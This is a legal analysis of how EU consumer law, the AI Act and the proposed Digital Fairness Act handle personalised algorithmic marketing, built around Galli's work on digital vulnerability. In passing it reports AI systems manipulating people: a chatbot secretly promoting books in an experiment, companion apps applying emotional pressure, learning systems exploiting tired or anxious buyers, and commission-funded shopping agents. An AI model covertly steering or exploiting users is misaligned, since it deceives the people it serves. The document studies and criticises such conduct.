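It is less clear how a court should treat the deadline's effect. About two-thirds of the buyers would not have bought without the deadline, which suggests a strong effect. Yet roughly 96% of the group behaved as they would have without it, so one could equally say that the average member was unlikely to be affected. The directive does not set a percentage that would settle the question. An enforcer might do better to focus on smaller decisions, because the Commission's guidance treats viewing content or visiting a website as a transactional decision, and a deadline may well change how many people click even if it leads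 to few extra sales.

De Mari Casareto dal Verme raises a further doubt. A company might argue that its technology detects what people really want, so they would have made the same decision anyway. This argument fails for the midnight offer, because the comparison group shows that most of the buyers would not have bought without it. It is stronger when a company only predicts preferences and never runs a test.

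### Does the trader have to know?

The German legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whose argument De Mari Casareto dal Verme takes up, noticed another gap. Article 9(c) covers only a trader who exploits a misfortune or other serious circumstance "of which the trader is aware". The company in *Orange Polska* knew that the courier was standing there, but a learning system may exploit people's weaknesses as a side effect of improving its results, without the trader realising.

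Galli hoped to use the same provision, and asked whether the "circumstance" could include private facts that advertisers already use, such as a recent divorce, or even the short periods of weakness everyone has during a day. That is far from the wording. In the example of the midnight shop, tiredness at one in the morning is hardly a grave misfortune, and the shop has only a profile and a number.

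Hacker's point is probably less damaging than it appears, because Article 9 lists factors for a court to consider, and only one of them involves the trader's awareness. Another is timing, which would count against a shop that presents deadlines to consumers only in the early hours of the morning. But "exploiting" a position of power is part of the definition of undue influence, and a court could easily interpret that word as requiring some knowledge.

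As one solution, Natali Helberger and colleagues proposed in 2021 that traders should have to prove that their strategies for exploiting data are fair. The midnight shop would then have to find out why its deadline worked, which it now has no reason to do.

### Professional diligence

Galli's second route is the general clause, which requires a breach of professional diligence but no pressure. In 2021 Galli applied it to a case much like the midnight offer. Alice, an 18-year-old, spends a week reading about diets and about depression linked to being overweight. On Saturday she comes home anxious about what to wear that evening, opens Facebook and sees an advertisement for a leather jacket with the words "Ready for the night?" and a 30% discount. She spends her week's pocket money on it. The advertisement contains no lie or emotional claim, and only the choice of whom to show it to and when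 is questionable.

Nobody has worked out what professional diligence requires of algorithmic marketing. Writing in 2021, Galli notes that commentators had concentrated on material distortion instead, and that no member state had said what diligence means for this kind of marketing. Industry codes did not settle the question either. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code, marketers should not exploit misfortune or suffering without good reason, but the code is voluntary and was not written with learning algorithms in mind.

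The definition also refers to "honest market practice", which could favour the shop. If most online retailers run such tests, a judge might conclude that testing is what an ordinary careful retailer does. Galli answers that "honest" and "good faith" are moral terms, so a common practice can still fall short of them. He builds on a suggestion by the Danish scholar Jan Trzaskowski that consumers may expect traders not to use information about them in harmful ways. A trader could then be in breach if it uses emotional information that it *should know* is likely to distort an average consumer's behaviour.

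This is Galli's most useful idea about the existing law, because it deals with both pressure and awareness. The shop could not defend itself by saying it never looked at why the deadline worked. If software finds that an offer sells only after midnight, a diligent trader might have to investigate why, and stop using the offer if the reason is that buyers are exhausted. But this duty is only a proposal. Terryn and Martos Marquez still describe traders' responsibilities under professional diligence as uncertain, and a company could fairly object that nobody had told it about the duty in advance.

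### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, contains two bans on manipulation that resemble the directive's rules. The bans have applied since February 2025.

| | Undue influence (UCPD) | Manipulative AI (Article 5(1)(a)) | Exploitative AI (Article 5(1)(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Pressure from a position of power | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
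| Effect on the person | Significantly limited ability to decide, and an actual or likely change in a transactional decision | Appreciably impaired ability to decide, and a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Materially distorted behaviour |
| Further harm | None required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The AI Act avoids Mik's objection, since neither of its bans mentions pressure. It also partly meets Hacker's, because it covers systems that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, whether or not that was their objective. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt, though, about manipulative techniques that a system learned and nobody chose. The enforcer also has to prove significant harm, which the UCPD does not require.

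That threshold excludes most marketing. The Commission's original proposal covered only physical and psychological harm. The final text also covers economic harm, which Terryn and Martos Marquez welcome. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission likewise counts financial loss, and it considers factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Someone who buys a fairly priced kettle at one in the morning has not suffered significant harm on any of these measures. Either ban would apply much more plausibly to a lender whose system learned to steer people in serious debt towards ruinous loans.

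The second ban also covers fewer weaknesses than the version the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. That version included a person's "known or predicted personality traits", as De Mari Casareto dal Verme records, which closely matches Galli's worry about prediction. The final law leaves those words out, so the ban does not cover a company that targets people because they are anxious, unless their age, disability or social or economic situation is also involved. Similarly, the Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, with some exceptions, but not in shops.

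Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate their users, but it does not apply to practices that the UCPD already covers. Terryn and Martos Marquez think this exception removes much of the protection, because the UCPD covers all dealings between businesses and consumers. A platform accused of manipulating shoppers can therefore argue that its conduct falls under the UCPD, which again requires the enforcer to show undue influence or a lack of professional diligence.

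## Average and vulnerable consumers, hidden practices and proposed remedies

Unless a practice is on the blacklist, an enforcer must show that it was likely to affect a certain kind of consumer, usually the average one. Galli's deeper criticism of the directive is that this standard does not suit marketing that differs from person to person. He also thinks that hardly anyone except the target can notice such marketing.

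### The average consumer

Behavioural economists have found that people have limited willpower, rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. The average consumer assumed in EU law has these weaknesses to a much lesser degree. Galli thinks AI widens this gap, because a company can now estimate how far each customer tends to depart from rational choice. If the company used those estimates to pick whom to target, a court would judge it by the likely effect on somebody more careful than those people.

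In his thesis, Galli links the demanding average-consumer standard to a change in EU policy around the turn of the millennium. Legislators came to see consumers less as the weaker party and more as confident shoppers who would buy across borders if the rules were the same everywhere. A trader who can assume a reasonably careful reader can print one label for the whole EU. That assumption is fair for a label that careful and careless people all see, but much less fair if the trader chose the reader because she was likely to be careless.

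The Court of Justice has since partly addressed this criticism. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, November 2024), which concerned loans offered together with unrelated insurance, an Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still resemble the perfectly rational *homo economicus* or should reflect research on bounded rationality. The Court kept the old definition but held that it allows for constraints, such as cognitive biases, that impair a person's decisions.

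An authority can therefore argue that the framing of an offer would have misled even a reasonably careful person, though it still has to prove the likely effect in the specific case. This answers much of the complaint about rationality but helps less with personalisation, because the average consumer is assumed to have common biases, and a learning system may find a weakness that few other people share.

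The judgment also allows an authority that has found such a practice unfair to order the lender to leave a reasonable time between signing the two contracts, unless a milder measure would work equally well. This unusual remedy gives customers time to think, which fits Galli's argument better than the disclosure duties he criticised in the Omnibus Directive.

### Who counts as vulnerable

The directive separately protects people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Galli attributes this mainly to the Nordic countries, whose own laws had long shielded such groups from targeted marketing.

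The provision is hard to use because the group has to be clearly identifiable and the practice must be likely to distort the behaviour of that group only. If a confusing loan offer misleads many pensioners and also a fair number of people in their thirties, it is unclear whether a court could assess the offer from the pensioners' perspective. Galli noted in 2021 that no national court had yet asked the Court of Justice to interpret the provision.

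His main objection in the 2020 article is that the categories describe what people are like and leave out what is happening to them. Someone may be vulnerable because she does not speak the language well or has never used the technology before. She may also be susceptible to only one sales technique. With personalised marketing, Galli argues, even a well-informed and circumspect person can become vulnerable at some point during the day, and the company's own conduct may be the cause. This is why he talks about "personalised harm". He wants the law to step in when a company deliberately makes someone vulnerable, as well as when it exploits an existing weakness.

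Galli devotes a chapter of the thesis to what he calls "digital vulnerability", starting with a dispute among legal theorists. Martha Fineman holds that vulnerability is part of being human, which would make vulnerable consumers the norm. Her critics reply that if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer identifies the people who most need help. Galli takes up a suggestion that lawyers should stop using vulnerability as a label and instead look for the "drivers" that turn a general possibility of harm into actual unfairness. A 2016 study for the Commission had already grouped such drivers into people's biases, how a market works, barriers to access and a person's current situation.

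Galli offers no new definition, and considers an exhaustive one nearly impossible. He still recognises that teenagers and older people face particular problems online, but adds a new kind of group that software creates. Unlike teenagers, who usually know that they are teenagers and are treated as such, the members of a cluster that an algorithm derives from browsing habits do not know that they are in it, and the cluster may have no name. The late-night customers in the midnight-offer example are such a cluster.

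Galli concedes that fixed categories give traders legal certainty. His more flexible approach could also lead companies to collect more of the intimate data that worries him, because a company that has to avoid exploiting people's weak moments may feel obliged to look for them.

### A yardstick of one person

The contrast between rational and vulnerable consumers also omits the existing rule for practices directed at a particular group. Courts assess such a practice from the perspective of that group's average member, and nobody has to prove infirmity or credulity. A court could arguably treat a cluster of consumers identified by an algorithm as such a group.

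The Commission went further in its guidance on the directive in December 2021, seven months after Galli defended his thesis. It accepts that an enforcer can assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person the trader targeted, and that vulnerability can depend on context. One of its examples is a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their life and times emotional advertisements to match.

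The guidance is close to what Galli had asked for. If a practice harms only one person, the enforcer can assess it by its effect on that person. But the guidance does not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether the directive's wording allows a benchmark based on a single person.

Courts would also have to decide what to assume about the targeted consumer. If they still expect her to be reasonably circumspect, they will again overlook the weaknesses that made her easy to influence. If they consider her as she was, tired and impulsive, nearly every message targeted at her will count as likely to influence her, because the company chose it for that reason. The case would then depend on whether the company breached professional diligence or applied pressure, and the law on those questions was already uncertain.

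### Practices that only the target sees

Galli's second criticism concerns enforcement. Competitors and officials could see advertisements on billboards, in newspapers and on television just as everyone else could, so many member states rely on public authorities to police marketing. But when a system tailors its marketing to each consumer, only that consumer sees it, and she may not realise that anyone is manipulating her. Companies keep their algorithms secret, most people could not understand them anyway, and some learning systems are opaque even to experts.

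Even a consumer who notices the manipulation will often let it go, because complaining is more trouble than the loss is worth. Galli argues that many such small losses can still add up to a serious breach of principles society has agreed on.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports Galli on how hard manipulation is to detect, since participants rarely spotted the books that a chatbot was secretly promoting. But Galli could have put the problem more strongly. Even an alert customer sees only her own screen. She may notice a deadline, but she cannot know that other people got the same offer without one, or that deadlines sell best to people like her. Only a comparison between customers would reveal this, and the company has the records needed to make it.

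Outsiders can sometimes detect hidden practices themselves. De Freitas and colleagues found emotional pressure in companion apps by saying goodbye to the apps and reading the replies. This method works less well when a system tailors its treatment of people to months of personal history, which a researcher with a new account does not have. An authority would then need the company's own records and a reason to request them.

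### What Galli took from the DETOUR Act

Galli found a possible answer in the DETOUR Act, a bill that US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in April 2019. It would have applied only to very large online services. Galli gives the threshold as one million users in any 30-day period, but the bill set it at 100 million.

- A platform would need informed consent from each user before sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments.
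- At least every 90 days, it would have to tell users which experiments it had included them in to increase engagement or sales. It would also have to publish a general account of such experiments.
- A review board inside the company would have to approve each experiment beforehand.
- Industry associations could register as standards bodies and write design guidelines, for example on default settings that help users make their own decisions.

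The bill would also have prohibited interfaces that impair users' autonomy in order to obtain their consent or data. That ban would not have covered a manipulative sales page, so the bill's rules on experiments are more relevant to Galli's purposes.

Their definition of an experiment is very broad. Galli thinks it would cover A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors, but he is unsure about reinforcement learning. If the definition did cover it, he suggests, a platform would have to explain how its algorithm works and how it might distort people's decisions. This would be difficult, because a reinforcement learning system experiments every time it shows someone a page. A regulator would learn little from a list of tests, and much more from the results for different groups of customers.

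One weakness of consent is that a company could ask for it in a box that people tick without reading, as they do with cookies. The review board would be part of the company whose experiments it judged. The industry bodies could define conduct that the US Federal Trade Commission could not then prosecute, including minor changes to layout or text that result from testing. Galli's version for the EU is stricter on this last point because he wants an independent authority to supervise the people writing the standards.

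Galli expected the bill to take a long time to become law, if it ever did. Congress never passed it, and new versions from 2021 and 2023 also lapsed.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission accepts much of Galli's premise, writing that the directive's framework dates from before personalisation and the "data and attention economy". But the proposal keeps the general clause and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and adds a chapter on digital fairness. A breach of that chapter would be unfair in itself, so an enforcer would not also have to prove a breach of professional diligence.

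The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position by 12 November. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

| | DETOUR bill (2019) | Digital Fairness Act proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Very large online services | All traders dealing with consumers |
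| Manipulative interfaces | Banned if they impair autonomy to obtain consent or data | Banned if likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour |
| Experiments on users | Consent, review and regular disclosure | No apparent equivalent |
| Updating the rules | Industry standards bodies | Commission can add to the list of banned designs |
| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission | National authorities, and the Commission in some cross-border cases |

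#### Vulnerability and manipulative design

Article 5(3) would extend vulnerability to "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports this change because it recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, a point Galli made in 2020. However, the wording comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices, and "such gravity" suggests bereavement or serious debt more than a long day at work.

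In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaigning network European Digital Rights (EDRi), includes exhaustion and loneliness among the states that change how people respond to commercial pressure. She heads her discussion "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The new text has a gravity test that the 2021 guidance lacks, so it could protect fewer people than the Commission's own reading of the old text.

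Article 10, on manipulative interfaces, looks more useful for Galli's purposes. It requires neither pressure nor a position of power, so it avoids Eliza Mik's objection that algorithmic marketing does not pressure anyone. It also covers every trader with an online interface, so it would close the gap left by the similar ban in the Digital Services Act. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had called for such ambitious rules in *Digital Fairness Act* before the proposal came out. They argued that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that unequal power and information make it easier.

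A list of ten banned designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, would supplement the general ban. The Commission could update this list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist. For a practice not on the list, a court would still have to decide whether the interface "manipulates" someone, and Galli's borrowed definition shows how hard that is.

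#### Personalised advertising and prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader uses specially protected data, such as health data, or knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. An inference that an adult is depressed would probably count as health data, but an inference that she is bored or lonely probably would not. Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

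The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 omits this ban. The ban was probably the measure closest to Galli's argument about prediction.

The "reasonable certainty" threshold makes some sense for age. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended it for advertising to minors, and the proposal adds that traders need not process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. Without that limit, companies might have to investigate everyone. But the threshold works badly for vulnerability, because a learning system can charge desperate people more without labelling them as desperate, and the company could truthfully say it did not know. A duty to examine the system's results by customer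 group would address this problem more directly, and need not require new data.

#### Off switches, fines and missing disclosures

Under the proposal, companies would mostly have to let consumers turn off addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, and notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. The German law professor Christoph Busch is more positive about the off switch and calls the proposal the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*).

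Enforcement would become much stronger. The Commission could investigate some infringements that affect large parts of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In 2018, the Italian authority fined Facebook €10 million. Facebook's revenue that year was about $56 billion, so a 6% fine would have been over $3 billion.

However, a large fine does not help an authority find a practice that only the targeted consumer can see. The Commission does not list experiments on consumers among the subjects of its new rules, and the proposal does not appear to contain the duty to disclose them that Galli suggested.

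#### AI agents

The proposal does cover software that makes contracts for consumers, which Galli's article did not. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the firm William Fry, explains that consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a maximum price) or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. An agent funded by commissions, unlike one funded by subscriptions, could therefore not buy without asking.

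This should prevent an agent from quietly buying whatever pays its provider best. It may be less effective against a persuasive agent, because participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues also made the final choice themselves, and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect them.
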